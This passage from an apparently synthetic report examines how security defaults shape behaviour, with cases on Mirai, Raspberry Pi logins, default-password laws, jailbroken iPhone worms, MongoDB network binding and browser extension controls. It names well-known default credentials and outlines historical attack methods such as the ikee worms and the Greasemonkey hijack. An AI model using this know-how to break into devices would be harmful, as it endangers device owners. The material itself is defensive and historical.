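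Internet providers may also have caused most of the botnet's later decline. From September to February, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5 percent on Telefónica Colombia's network and by 90.2 percent on that of VNPT in Vietnam. The researchers suggest that some providers took action. It is unlikely that nearly all of Telefónica Colombia's affected customers changed their passwords within five months.

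### A password that hobbyists taught one another

Many camera owners never saw the login that Mirai used, but users of the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer popular with hobbyists and schools, typed in the default login themselves, following the instructions. For years, every new installation of the Pi's operating system had a user called "pi" with the password "raspberry". Tutorials, videos and forum answers repeated this login until most hobbyists knew it by heart.

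Raspberry Pi phased out its default login in stages. The early system gave an attacker both the username and the password, according to *Raspberry Pi OS Ditches the Default User Account*, an article on the hardware site Hackster.io. A later version opened with a setup program that asked for a new password, but users could press "Cancel" and keep the old one. In April 2022, the company removed the "pi" account from new installations and made the setup program compulsory, so everyone had to create a username and password before reaching the desktop (Raspberry Pi, 2022).

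The company admitted that a known username was not much of a weakness, since an attacker would still need the password and the owner would have to have turned on some form of remote access. It described its security changes over the years as a general precaution rather than a response to particular threats. The password "raspberry" does not appear among the 46 distinct passwords in Mirai's published code. The company's other two reasons were that most operating systems already worked this way and that some countries were introducing laws against default logins.

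Many of the 180 comments below the announcement came from people whose routines the change had disrupted. One wrote "RIP all my youtube tutorials." An instructor had 35 students setting up their first devices that week, many of them without success. Another user kept several Raspberry Pis on a well-protected internal network and expected to have to rewrite a lot of homemade software that assumed the "pi" account existed. A fourth objected that anyone who made a mistake setting up a login on a computer without a screen would be locked out and have to start again, all for "the illusion of improving security."

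Simon Long replied for the company that existing installations would keep their "pi" user, and that people setting up new ones could still enter "pi" and "raspberry" after a warning. A shared password matters much less on a machine that outsiders can't reach, so the complaint about the internal network is partly fair. But the developers of an installer can't know which machines will stay out of reach, and beginners following a tutorial are the most likely to connect one to the internet by accident.

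The old tutorials stayed online. In *Default Raspberry Pi OS password deprecated*, mpfl describes half an hour of failed logins, made worse by search results that still gave "raspberry" as the password. A hobbyist had the same trouble after reinstalling the system, according to *Fresh install on rpi3 after problems*, a thread on a satellite-tracking forum. Users of Node-RED, a home automation tool, passed on a warning in a thread titled *FYI* to save others the frustration.

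These failures show why a new default can change a habit that advice has not changed. Before April 2022, someone who followed an outdated guide got a working computer with a password that everyone knew. Afterward, the same guide led to "Access denied", and the reader had to find out what had changed. Nobody had to correct thousands of web pages first. The announcement and the forum threads don't show how many people chose "raspberry" anyway, so the effect on actual passwords is unknown.

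Raspberry Pi used the same approach in 2026, when it began to require a password for administrator commands on new installations. Existing installations again stayed as they were, and users could switch the requirement off. The complaints were also similar to the earlier ones. One commenter expected trouble for the "copy paste crowd", who borrowed scripts written to run such commands without a password.

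### What the law requires of passwords

In an early American case about home cameras, the FTC filed a complaint against TRENDnet, a company with about 80 employees that sold cameras for watching homes and babies and advertised them as secure. According to the complaint, the cameras asked for a username and password by default, but faulty software let anyone with a camera's internet address watch the video without logging in. In January 2012 a hacker made the flaw public, and others posted links to nearly 700 live feeds, which the FTC says showed babies asleep in their cribs and adults going about their daily lives. TRENDnet put a fix on its website, but customers had to go there and install it.

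The FTC (2014) approved the final order that February, forbidding TRENDnet to misrepresent the security of its cameras. The order runs for 20 years, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Announces Settlement with Security Camera Retailer After Hacking Exposed Private Feeds*. It binds only TRENDnet, and the case created no general rule about factory passwords. The order would also have been an awkward model for dealing with Mirai, because the makers of the infected cameras had promised nothing to Krebs or Dyn, whereas TRENDnet had made promises to the people it harmed.

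General rules on passwords came later. The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018). ETSI (2020), a European standards organization, then published EN 303 645, a standard for connected consumer products. The UK Government followed with the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* regulations (2023).

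| | California, SB-327 | EN 303 645 | UK rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since January 1, 2020 | Voluntary standard since June 2020 | Law since April 29, 2024 |
| Password | Unique to each device, or the user must create a new login before first access | Unique to each device or chosen by the user, except in the factory state | Unique to each product or chosen by the user, except in the factory state |
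| Unique passwords that are easy to guess | Not mentioned | The way they are generated must reduce the risk of automated attacks | Forbidden, including simple number sequences and unprotected serial numbers |
| Repeated guessing | Not mentioned | The device must make it impracticable, unless its hardware is too limited | Not mentioned |

California's law requires a device to have reasonable security features but does not ban shared passwords outright. A manufacturer can meet the requirement with either of the two password options in the table, which apply only if someone can log in to the device from outside the local network. That limit made more sense when home networks kept strangers out. Censys describes a recent botnet, Kimwolf, that gets into home networks through other compromised devices and attacks equipment that was never meant to be exposed to the internet.

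The amended version of this law has been in place in California since January 2023, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.91.04*. The new text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, also lets a manufacturer qualify through a labeling scheme that includes outside testing. Only the state's attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce the law, so camera buyers and botnet victims cannot sue under it. The law explicitly does not require manufacturers to prevent owners from modifying their own devices, which matters to the hobbyists who replace router firmware.

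EN 303 645 covers more of the ways into a device, since it applies to all of the device's passwords and its explanatory text mentions both user interfaces and network protocols. A manufacturer that protects the settings page but leaves a shared login on Telnet, which Mirai exploited, therefore doesn't comply. The exception for the factory state lets a company ship every unit with the password "admin" as long as setup replaces it. ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), a revision of the standard, also advises against using passwords for logins between machines.

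The standard is voluntary, according to *Consumer IoT* from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, though the EU has since passed a binding Cyber Resilience Act. In the UK, a company that meets the standard's two provisions on unique passwords counts as complying with the country's password rule. The UK did not adopt the provision against repeated guessing, but it does require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting security flaws and to state how long they will provide security updates.

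None of these rules prevents an owner from choosing "123456". The UK bans guessable passwords only when the manufacturer generates them. In its explanatory text, ETSI says a user's password should follow best practice, but it requires only that the user define the password.

Raspberry Pi seems to have expected stricter laws. A reader commented on the 2022 announcement that the legislation concerned passwords, not usernames. Long replied that lawmakers probably meant both, and predicted that the username "pi" would eventually become unusable. The UK rules regulate only passwords and exempt desktop and laptop computers.

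### New devices and the ones already installed

All these rules apply to manufacturers and the products they sell, so a camera installed in 2015 can keep its default password until it breaks. If, for illustration, owners retire 15 percent of the remaining old devices each year, 72 percent are still running after two years and 44 percent after five. Even if every new camera had a unique password, attackers would still find plenty of old ones without one.

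Many owners cannot fix the problem themselves. Censys explains that the manufacturer usually supplies a device's software as a single sealed package, so owners have to wait for its next release to fix a flaw in any part. For a discontinued product, that release may never come, and a unique password does not fix outdated software. In July 2026, more than 500,000 devices on the internet were still running Boa, a small web server whose developers stopped work on it in 2005. At least 82,000 of those devices were Wi-Fi cameras.

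Scans provide less evidence about the passwords themselves. Censys counted 117,000 login pages for one type of home fiber router and takes the number as a sign that many owners never changed the factory settings. That may well be true, but some owners may have changed the password and left the page visible. As with the wardrivers, finding out would require trying to log in.

Botnets descended from Mirai are still active. The internet company Cloudflare ranked Mirai-based traffic as the third most common type of network-layer attack in early 2025, according to figures cited by Censys. On March 19, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had taken down the control servers of several botnets, including Kimwolf and a Mirai descendant called Aisuru. Only 9 percent of Aisuru's known servers stayed active, but four months later the number of known servers was more than double what it had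 been before the operation.

That count comes from a public database to which volunteers report servers, so some of the increase may reflect volunteers looking more closely. Nokia's researchers, who took part in the operation, found something similar with Kimwolf, which split into more than 20 competing botnets. The number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. Police could seize the servers, but the vulnerable devices remained in people's homes, where other operators could take them over.

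These numbers don't show that the password laws have failed. The scans mix devices sold before and after the laws took effect, in places with and without such laws. There are also more connected devices now, so the number exposed can rise even as the share with a factory password falls. And many of today's attacks don't depend on passwords. Aisuru's operators keep looking for new flaws in device software, as Antonakakis and colleagues predicted attackers would once the easy logins ran out.

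The laws also don't explain every improvement. Mirai shrank from about 300,000 devices to 100,000 by February 2017, a year and a half before California's governor signed SB-327. Most of the infected devices were in countries that neither California nor the UK can regulate. A Californian or British law can protect a camera owner in Brazil or Vietnam only if the manufacturer decides that one worldwide version of its software is cheaper than two.

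The Raspberry Pi is more direct evidence that legislation can change a default, because the company cited legislation as a reason for the change. But it made the change two years before the UK rules took effect. If other manufacturers also acted early, products sold just before and just after April 2024 would differ little, even if the law had caused the improvement.

A better test would be to buy the same kinds of product from different years and countries, set them up as an ordinary customer would, and check whether a factory login still works. The study of 40 routers described earlier did part of this, but it included some bought in China, so it does not show how many broke a law. The UK government must publish its first review of the rules by April 2029.

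## Jailbroken iPhones and MongoDB: risks copied from setup guides

Camera owners' risky passwords mostly came from the manufacturer. Owners of jailbroken iPhones and people running the database MongoDB often opened their systems to strangers themselves, by following instructions that ended as soon as the tool worked. They had no sign that a step was missing, like the programmers who copied code from Stack Overflow that ran but was insecure.

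### A password that every iPhone shared

Jailbreaking removes Apple's restrictions on an iPhone so the owner can install software Apple has not approved, often from an unofficial store called Cydia. Cisco Talos' *Help us help you* gives an estimate that 1.1 million of the 13 million iPhones in the United States were jailbroken in August 2009.

One of Cydia's packages was OpenSSH, which lets an owner log in to the phone from a computer and change its files. Apple had set the password for the administrator account, "root", to "alpine" on every iPhone. This hardly mattered on an unmodified phone, which did not accept remote logins. Once the owner installed OpenSSH, anyone who could reach the phone over a network could log in and take full control.

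iClarified's *How to Install OpenSSH on Your iPhone* takes the reader through seven steps in Cydia. It ends by saying that the reader can now connect with the username "root" and the password "alpine", and has no step for changing the password.

Other sources did include a warning. Carr (2009) wrote that the advice had always been to change the password after installing OpenSSH. Ashley Towns, a 21-year-old Australian programmer, saw such a warning in big bold letters and wondered how many people had followed it. Towns scanned part of a mobile network and found 26 phones running the service, 25 of which still had the default password, according to One Big News' *No regrets from Aussie IPhone virus creator* (2009).

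That sample is tiny, and its only source is a person who then wrote a worm and had reason to make its victims look careless. Even if the 26 phones had been a random sample, the true share could have been as low as about 80 percent, which would still mean that the warning had failed with most of the people it was meant for.

Accounts differ on whether jailbreaking itself turned on remote access. Carr says it did not, and the developer of the jailbreak tool blackra1n confirmed this for that tool, according to Cult of Mac's *How To*. But *Implications of Social and Organizational Structure in Large-Scale Malware Pandemics* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2010) says that some jailbreaking programs left the remote access service running with the default password. People who used those programs could have been exposed without opening an OpenSSH guide or seeing a warning.

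### Three weeks in November 2009

On November 2, some iPhone owners in the Netherlands saw a message on their screens saying that their phone was insecure and had been hacked. A Dutch teenager had searched T-Mobile's address range for iPhones and logged in with the default password, according to *Dutch Attacker Hijacked iPhones, Demanded Ransom* (Prince, 2009). The message sent victims to a website that charged €4.95 for instructions on securing the phone. *What lessons can be learned from the iPhone worms?* (Willis, 2009) reports that the attacker apologized the same day and posted the instructions for free.

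Towns created the ikee worm two days later. It searched for iPhones running OpenSSH, logged in with the password "alpine", copied itself over and changed the wallpaper to a picture of Rick Astley. It also turned off SSH but didn't change the password, so an owner who turned SSH back on could catch the worm again. Towns later found that the Australian carriers Telstra and Vodafone blocked these connections between phones, while Optus did not. An Optus customer was therefore at much greater risk than a Telstra customer who had followed the same guide.

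The worm did some damage, though Towns called it harmless. iTnews' *Jailbroken iPhones fall victim to Australian virus* reports that the first version passed victims' private wallpaper photos to other infected phones, including a picture of someone's child. One user blamed it for a bill $200 over the usual limit. The Next Web's *iPhone Virus Creator “Never Expected It To Go This Far”* (2009) reports that some people doubted Towns had written the worm and suspected that the code came from European hackers who had posted it online a few weeks earlier. The worm was still infecting iPhones on the Optus network in mid-November.

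On November 18, Scott McIntyre of the Dutch internet provider XS4ALL sent other network operators a warning titled *Possibly a new Jailbroken iPhone worm?* (2009). The warning described a sudden rise in customers whose connections were searching T-Mobile's network for phones to log in to. Every customer who had replied so far owned a jailbroken iPhone with the old password. None had Rick Astley on the screen, but some had noticed that their batteries drained quickly.

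This was a criminal successor to ikee that researchers named iKee.B. Porras and colleagues found that each infected phone contacted a server in Lithuania every five minutes for new commands. One command changed the phone's own list of internet addresses, so that ING customers who typed the Dutch bank's address reached an imitation site. The attack had the same effect as a false DNS server on a home router. The released version also contained code for stealing all the owner's text messages, but the author had disabled it.

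Unlike ikee, iKee.B replaced "alpine" with its own fixed password. An owner who then followed a guide to changing the password would presumably have failed at the step that requires the old one.

Porras and colleagues thought the worm was unlikely to grow much. They called an infection "a self-inflicted wound" and saw no need for Apple to issue a fix. The Lithuanian server was taken down soon after the outbreak.

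### What the guides and the store changed

iClarified reacted quickly. On the evening of November 2 it published its news story on the Dutch attack and, with the same time stamp, *How to Change the Root SSH Password on Your iPhone* (2009). The new guide was incomplete. Nine days later a reader pointed out that the iPhone had a second account, "mobile", which also had the password "alpine" and could open the owner's email, text messages and contacts. Several people thanked the reader and changed both.

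The same reader explained that restoring the phone's firmware always brought back the old passwords. Some of McIntyre's customers had restored their phones because of the battery drain, and this removed the worm. But if they jailbroke the phone again and followed the old OpenSSH guide, they were exposed again.

Guides with the old instructions continued to appear alongside the new ones. iClarified's *How to Install OpenSSH on Your iPad*, written for a device that Apple first sold in 2010, still ends by giving the username "root" and the password "alpine", with no step for changing the password. Ezpert Gadgetry's *Guide to OpenSSH iPhone/iPad* (2010) instead has readers change the root password before installing OpenSSH, so a reader who stops halfway has a safer phone and no remote access.

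The Cydia store could reach more people than any guide. By August 2010, when users first opened Cydia or its rival, Rock, the store warned them to change the root password, according to *Jailbreak SSH horrors strike back* (Fuller, 2010). Fuller complained that these warnings neglected the "mobile" account. Cydia also has instructions that cover both accounts, but users still have to follow them.

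A stronger fix was available at the time. Willis notes that on Maemo, Nokia's system for handheld devices, installing OpenSSH automatically prompted the user to replace the default password. One commenter on Willis's article thought nobody should distribute a package that allowed remote administrator logins with a known password. Another recalled that the iPhone package could not prompt the user for anything during installation.

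Many people in online discussions thought the owner was responsible. Forcing owners to change the password also had a practical drawback, since anyone who forgot the new one could be locked out. This happened to a commenter on iClarified's password guide, who had reinstalled OpenSSH without success and wanted "alpine" back. A prompt during installation would have caused more lockouts, though forgetting a password seems a smaller problem than sharing one with every other iPhone owner.

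Apple had little reason to act, because its warranty did not cover jailbroken phones and bad publicity about jailbreaking may have suited the company. The default password, "alpine", therefore far outlasted the worms. Elcomsoft's *iOS Jailbreaks, SSH, and root Password* still gives it as the default when discussing later jailbreaks, some of which install remote access immediately. iDownloadBlog's *How to change the root user password on a rootless jailbreak*, written for phones running iOS 15 or later, only recommends a new password.

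Nobody appears to have repeated Towns's scan after the attacks. The guides and the store's warnings show that the community talked about the password much more than before, but it is unknown how many people changed it.

### Which connections a database accepts

MongoDB is a program that stores data for websites and other software. Like any server program, it has a setting for where it listens for requests. If it listens only on "localhost", only programs on the same computer can send it requests. If it listens on all network interfaces, any machine that can reach the computer can send them too, and that may include every machine on the internet.

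Early versions of MongoDB listened on all network interfaces and did not require a login. A developer who kept the database on one machine and the website on another could connect the two immediately, but a stranger who found the database's address could connect just as easily. A user named Nakano pointed this out in MongoDB's public issue tracker, called the setting a little dangerous and asked for a local-only default. That request has three votes. Shtylman, in *[SECURITY] mongodb 10gen debian package listens on all interfaces by default*, later reported the same setting in the company's Debian Linux package, and that report has two votes.

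Debian's volunteers had already set their own MongoDB package to the safer default of listening only on localhost, because the database "needs some tuning to become secure", according to the notes shipped with version 1.4.4. So two Debian users could install the same database and get opposite defaults, depending on whether their guide sent them to Debian's package or the company's.

MongoDB changed its own default in two steps:

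| MongoDB version | What listened only on localhost by default |
|---|---|
| Before 2.6 | Some packages made by others, such as Debian's |
| 2.6 (April 2014) to 3.4 | Also the company's packages for the main families of Linux |
| 3.6 (late 2017) and later | The program itself, however the user installs it |

The first step left a gap because the protection depended on a line in the packaged configuration file. Gutierrez points out in *Update mongodb.conf to match current bindIpAll and bindIp behavior* that a comment beside that line told users how to undo it. If users disabled the line, or replaced the file with one from a tutorial that lacked it, MongoDB went back to listening on all network interfaces. From version 3.6, the protection applies even if the configuration file doesn't mention the setting.

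Percona's *MongoDB 3.6 Community*, from a company that distributes its own version of the database, plays down the second step because packages had accepted only local connections by default for years. That is fair for people who installed a package and left its configuration alone. But MongoDB states that before 3.6 only its packages for those Linux systems had this default, so anyone who downloaded the bare program still got one that accepted remote connections.

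In January 2015, however, the MongoDB package in the development version of Fedora, another Linux system, went back to listening on all network interfaces. In *MongoDB Security & Defaults*, Brown (2015) asked for the change to be reversed. Another developer replied that there was no risk, because Fedora did not start the database automatically and its firewall blocked outside connections. This was true of a fresh installation, but a setup guide has to tell readers to start the database and, if their website runs on another machine, to open the firewall as well.

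In January 2017, attackers began wiping MongoDB databases that accepted outside connections without a login, and left notes demanding bitcoin for the data. The company's Linux packages had accepted only local connections by default for almost three years, but that safer default had clearly not reached every server. Version 3.6, released later that year, made it the default for all MongoDB builds. The attacks may have hastened the change, but users had been asking for it long before.

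### Why people reopened it

A website on another machine can't reach a local-only database, so many users have a good reason to override the default. According to MongoDB's *Make JSTests use the localhost network interface*, the new default also forced the company's own developers to add many "listen everywhere" settings to their automated tests, because the tests ran several copies of the database that contacted one another through the computer's public address.

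Setup guides soon included instructions for overriding the new default. dbaplus Community's *MongoDB 3.6 RC3 Release Highlights & Common Pitfalls Explained* presents the default as a source of startup trouble and recommends making the database listen on all addresses. MongoDB documents the same override, but with a warning to secure the database first and at least consider requiring a login. Someone who copies only the setting brings back the old risk, because version 3.6 restricted network access by default but didn't make a password compulsory.

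### New installations and the existing total

The number of exposed servers can therefore stay high even if a new default works well. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose 40,000 database servers are exposed to the internet, and owners shut down or secure 15 percent of them each year. People install 60,000 new servers a year, and 10 percent of those end up exposed. The number of exposed servers stays at 40,000, because 6,000 are added and 6,000 are removed each year.

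Then a new default cuts the exposed share of new installations from 10 to 4 percent. The remaining 4 percent come from copied configurations and deliberate overrides. In the same year, the database becomes more popular and installations rise to 120,000 servers a year. The total number of exposed servers each year is the newly exposed ones plus 85 percent of the previous year's total.

| Years after the change | Old default, installations double | New default, installations double | New default, installations steady |
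|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 46,000 | 38,800 | 36,400 |
| 2 | 51,100 | 37,780 | 33,340 |
| 5 | 62,250 | 35,550 | 26,650 |

In the middle column, a new installation is 60 percent less likely to be exposed, but the total number of exposed servers has fallen by only 11 percent after five years. That total understates the default's effect, because there would have been about 26,700 more exposed servers under the old default. About half of the 35,550 that remain were installed before the change, so the new default never applied to them. The other half are newer servers whose owners opened them.

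Old software stays online for a long time. Trovato (2026) used internet-wide scans of servers of all kinds and found that many run software that no longer receives security updates.

A count of reachable servers includes those that ask for a password, and the same problem affects counts of exposed copies of the personal agent OpenClaw. A better way to judge a new default would be to measure the share of each year's new installations that accept outside connections without a login. Version numbers are only a rough substitute for installation dates. If an owner upgrades an old server to MongoDB 3.6 but keeps a configuration file that makes it accept connections on all network interfaces, a scan will show a new version that is still open.

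## Browser extensions: when the store sets the rules

MongoDB's developers could change the default in new versions but not on servers that were already running. A browser maker has more control because it can disable an add-on that a user installed years earlier. In the 2010s, Google and Mozilla began using this power to enforce general rules. Before that, the people who wrote and shared add-ons set many of their own rules.

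### Greasemonkey and its scripts

In 2005 many of these people used Greasemonkey, a Firefox extension by the programmer Aaron Boodman. It ran user scripts, short programs that change a web page after it reaches the browser. A script could, for example, remove ads or add other stores' prices to a book's Amazon page. Users also found uses for it that Boodman had not expected, according to Greasespot's *Workarounds for missing XMLHttpRequest, DOMParser, and XMLSerializer* (2005), a post on the project's blog.

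A user script could read everything on the page, including a password as the user typed it. From March 2005 it could also exchange data with any other website. Browsers don't let a page's own code do this, because the page could then use a visitor's browser to read private sites, such as an employer's internal website. The price-comparison script needed this exemption to fetch prices from other stores, but a malicious script could use it to send passwords to an attacker.

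That month, Boodman advised people to choose scripts carefully and suggested that those who couldn't read the code might wait until the community had a rating system. Boodman also planned an extension to stop scripts from sending data elsewhere, but dropped the idea after realizing that a script could add a stolen password to every link on the page and wait for the user to click one.

In *Understanding the Greasemonkey vulnerability*, Simon Willison (2005) put the norm more strictly, telling readers never to install a script from an untrusted source without reviewing its code. Each script was a single readable file, so an experienced programmer could review it, but most other users could not.

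### The flaw of July 2005

On July 18, 2005, Mark Pilgrim, who had written a free book about Greasemonkey, announced a flaw that put people at risk even if all their scripts were harmless. A website could take over Greasemonkey's special powers in three steps, which O'Reilly's *Hack #12. Avoid Common Pitfalls* describes in detail:

1. Greasemonkey briefly added its special functions to the page so that user scripts could call them.
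2. The page's own code watched for that moment and kept a copy of the function that could contact any address.
3. That function also accepted the addresses of files on the user's computer, so the page could read a file and send it anywhere.

The attack worked on any page where at least one user script ran, and some scripts ran on every page. It could also list a folder's contents, so an attacker didn't need to know a file's name.

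Boodman responded the next day with version 0.3.5, which removed the special functions and broke many scripts. He told everyone to install it or turn Greasemonkey off. Pilgrim advised people to uninstall the extension altogether, according to *Greasemonkey Flaw Prompts Critical Uninstall Warning* (Naraine, 2005). He also wanted Mozilla's add-on site to replace it with a warning.

Other users were more forgiving. One commenter told Boodman not to apologize because "the bleeding edge of the web can cut," and RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, agreed. Boodman had heard no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw, though a victim would have seen nothing unusual.

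Naraine (2005) reported in *Greasemonkey Gets Security Makeover* that a test version with a proper fix came out less than two weeks after the discovery. It ran user scripts in a sandbox that the page's code could not enter, and it blocked access to files on the user's computer. The new design broke many scripts, and a book of Greasemonkey examples then in progress had to be completely rewritten. Greasespot (2012) calls this the only deliberate break with older scripts in the project's history before version 1.0. The break also spread the safer design, because authors whose scripts had stopped working had to adapt them.

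### What the community's ratings caught

The rating system that Boodman had hoped for came with userscripts.org, a website where people could share scripts and flag harmful ones. In July 2007 there were reports that someone had hacked the site and added code that stole login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. Willison (2007) soon clarified that nobody had hacked the site and that the bad scripts had come in through the regular submission process.

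In *Monkey-in-the-browser* (2014), Van Acker, Nikiforakis and colleagues tested how well the flags worked. Of the 86,358 scripts they downloaded from the site, users had marked 592 as harmful, with at least as many votes for the label as against it. The researchers examined all 592 and found nothing malicious in 466 (79 percent). Of the other 126, 70 stole login details.

Users evidently disagreed about what "harmful" meant. The researchers defined it narrowly as theft of private data or tricks that could earn an attacker money, so some of the 466 may have been merely annoying or broken. They did not manually check the unflagged scripts, so nobody knows how many malicious ones the community missed.

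Many harmless scripts were also carelessly written. Each script had a pattern for the addresses it should run on, and Greasemonkey compared that pattern with the whole address. An attacker could therefore make a script run on a bank's page by adding the name of the script's intended site to the end of the bank's address. This worked with 60.1 percent of the scripts.

A script that runs on the wrong page does little harm by itself, but 58 scripts had other flaws that would let an attacker steal a user's data from every site. The researchers built a working attack against one of these scripts, which had 1.2 million installations.

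Google had already designed a stricter kind of pattern, and Greasemonkey supported it. Only 2,324 scripts used it, and 770 of those also kept an unsafe old-style pattern, which canceled the benefit.

### How a trusted extension turns harmful

Chrome and Firefox extensions can have much the same access as user scripts. Encryption protects a page on its way to the browser, but an extension works inside the browser, where the page is readable and the user has already logged in. An extension with access to every site can read email and bank statements, record what the user types and change what appears on the screen. Ad blockers, translators and password managers need broad access, so users can't tell a good extension from a bad one by whether it requests that access.

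An extension can also turn harmful long after a user has decided to trust it. The developer may sell it, and the buyer then gets its users and the permissions they granted along with the code. Someone may steal the developer's store account, or the developer may start making money from users' data. In each case the browser installs the next version automatically, usually without asking the user if the new version needs no extra permissions. Automatic updates let Deutsche Telekom repair its customers' routers quickly, but they deliver harmful changes just as fast.

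In December 2024, an attacker gained access to the store account of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, and took control of its Chrome extension. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) cites a news report of 16 hacked Chrome extensions that exposed millions of users.

### Who reads a permission warning

Browsers list an extension's permissions when the user installs it, and the user can accept the whole list or cancel. Android phones used to handle apps the same way. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues reported two studies of whether people noticed and understood these lists.

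In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In a second study, researchers watched people install a coupon app on their own phones without telling them the study was about security. Of the 24 people counted, 4 looked at the permissions, 10 knew about them but didn't look, and 10 didn't know they existed. Three of those who knew about the permissions said they used to read them but had stopped. The researchers suspected fatigue, since about 90 percent of apps showed a permission warning.

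The results on understanding were worse. Only 8 of 302 survey participants correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though about half of the answers included at least one correct option.

Some mistakes came from the wording. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money," and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls.

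Neither sample represents Android users in general, because the survey participants had clicked on an ad offering a free song and the laboratory group was small. But the two groups came from different sources and gave similar results. Phones differ from browsers, but their permission lists work the same way. Similar fatigue is a concern with permission prompts in AI coding agents.

In the survey, 71 percent of respondents had read reviews before their last installation, and 6 of the 25 people interviewed in person had learned about an app's permissions from reviews or articles. The researchers suggested that the minority who understood permissions could protect everyone else by writing about them. This depends on a reviewer noticing the problem, and reviews written before a harmful update offer no warning of it.

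### Chrome accepts only its own store

A permission list doesn't help users who never see it. In 2013 many people had Chrome extensions they had not chosen. Installers for other Windows programs could add extensions, but Chrome was supposed to ask the user first. According to *Protecting Windows users from malicious extensions* (Kay, 2013), malicious installers bypassed this prompt and added extensions that changed the browser's settings, a leading cause of complaints from Windows users.

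Google responded by making Chrome for Windows accept only extensions from its own store. Kay (2014) announced in *Protecting Chrome users from malicious extensions* that enforcement began on May 27, 2014. Companies could still install their own extensions on computers they managed, and developers could load the ones they were working on.

The rule also applied to existing installations, unlike the laws on default passwords, which did not affect old cameras. Chrome could disable an extension that a user had installed from outside the store, and the user could not turn it back on unless its developer put it in the store.

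A year later, *Continuing to protect Chrome users from malicious extensions* (Leichtling, 2015) reported that requests for help removing unwanted extensions had fallen by 75 percent. This is Google's own figure, and it counts requests for help rather than infected computers, so it misses extensions that went unnoticed. But the rule targeted intrusive extensions that people did notice, so the drop is good evidence that it worked against those.

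Attackers adapted within the same year. Google had exempted the developer version of Chrome, so malware began switching ordinary users to it and installing malicious extensions there. Google then extended the rule to all versions on Windows and, from July 2015, to the Mac.

### Firefox requires a signature

Mozilla had the same problem with Firefox but wanted developers to remain free to distribute extensions on their own websites. Mozilla's *Introducing Extension Signing* (February 2015) describes a compromise. Developers could still offer an extension anywhere, but they first had to send it to Mozilla, which would check it and add a digital signature. After a transition period, the ordinary version of Firefox would refuse unsigned extensions.

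Hundreds of comments followed, many of them angry. Some users had written small extensions for themselves and saw no reason to send them to anyone. Others compared the plan to Apple's control of the iPhone and expected Mozilla to start rejecting extensions it merely disliked. One user often installed updates from developers' own websites because Mozilla took too long to review them. Hoffman-Andrews (2015), in *Firefox to require extensions be signed by addons.mozilla.org*, also worried that releases of HTTPS Everywhere, a privacy extension from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, could become very slow.

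The most common request was for a way to turn the check off. Mozilla's *The Case for Extension Signing* (2015) explains that the company refused because any program that could install an unwanted extension could also change a setting stored on the same computer. The program's makers could then claim that the user had agreed to the change somewhere in the license terms. Mozilla had many documented cases of add-ons disabling its protections. If the check was part of Firefox, anyone trying to get around it would have to tamper with the browser. Mozilla expected some criminals to do that, but not large software companies or popular download sites.

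This argument is strong for the average user, who gained protection and lost very little, but weaker for hobbyists. Mozilla offered them special versions of Firefox that would run unsigned extensions and promised to sign private extensions without publishing them. One commenter predicted that hobbyists would do whatever was easiest, either using a developer version or keeping an older Firefox.

Some users in *Future direction of Zotero Firefox add-on*, a forum thread about a tool for organizing research sources, postponed Firefox updates to keep an unsigned add-on called Prevent Duplicates. The signing rule was meant to make browsing safer, but it gave them a reason to go without the browser's latest security fixes. They didn't need to postpone updates yet, because the setting that turned off the signature check still worked in Firefox 47, more than a year after the announcement.

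Developers also doubted that Mozilla's check would stop malware. In *automated extension scanning is security theater (and here's code to prove it)*, Stillman (2015) showed that a harmful extension written in a few minutes could pass the automated part of the check. Mozilla developers replied that the scanner could still catch common bad patterns and that nobody had promised complete protection. The same question about what scanning can achieve now applies to registries of skills for AI agents.

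Signing was also useful apart from the scanner, because Mozilla now had a copy of every extension and could revoke any that turned out to be harmful. Mozilla's two posts give no measure of success comparable to Google's count of help requests, so the effect on users is harder to judge. Mozilla has kept the rule, and its *Signing and distributing your add-on* still lists versions of Firefox for developers and organizations that let users turn off the check.

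### The end of install buttons on other websites

Chrome's store rule still allowed inline installation, available since 2012, in which a button on a developer's website installed an extension from the store without the user visiting the store's page. Some sites used the button deceptively, and Google began disabling it for extensions it caught doing so. Chromium Blog's *Further protecting users from deceptive or confusing inline installation* (2018) reports that complaints had fallen by 65 percent since then. Fewer than 3 percent of extensions still used such tactics, but they drew 90 percent more complaints on average than the others.

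Google then removed the button for everyone in three steps. New extensions lost it on June 12, 2018, and existing ones on September 12. In December, Chrome 71 removed the function altogether. Anyone who clicked an install button now went to the store, where they could read the description and reviews.

According to Chromium Blog (2018), the main reason was that deceptive use of the button caused most complaints about unwanted extensions. This is hard to reconcile with the January figures. If 3 percent of extensions each draw 90 percent more complaints than each of the others, they account for less than 6 percent of all complaints. The two posts may be based on different kinds of complaint, or the January figure may have been adjusted for the number of users.

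Google also noted that people were less likely to uninstall or complain about extensions they had installed from the store. Reading the store's page may have helped them choose. But people who go to the store are often looking for a particular extension, so they would probably have been more satisfied anyway.

VentureBeat reported that critics thought these steps were turning the store into a walled garden, while Google maintained that the steps protected users. Deceptive installation continued after the change, and in 2019 Google announced another policy against it, this time for extensions that people installed through the store.

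### Manifest V3 and ad blockers

Manifest V3 is the current set of technical rules for Chrome extensions. Google proposed it in late 2018, and by the second half of 2025 Chrome had stopped running extensions built to the previous version. Manifest V3 bars extensions from downloading and running code that was not in the package submitted to the store. Otherwise, a developer could submit a harmless extension and have it download harmful code later.

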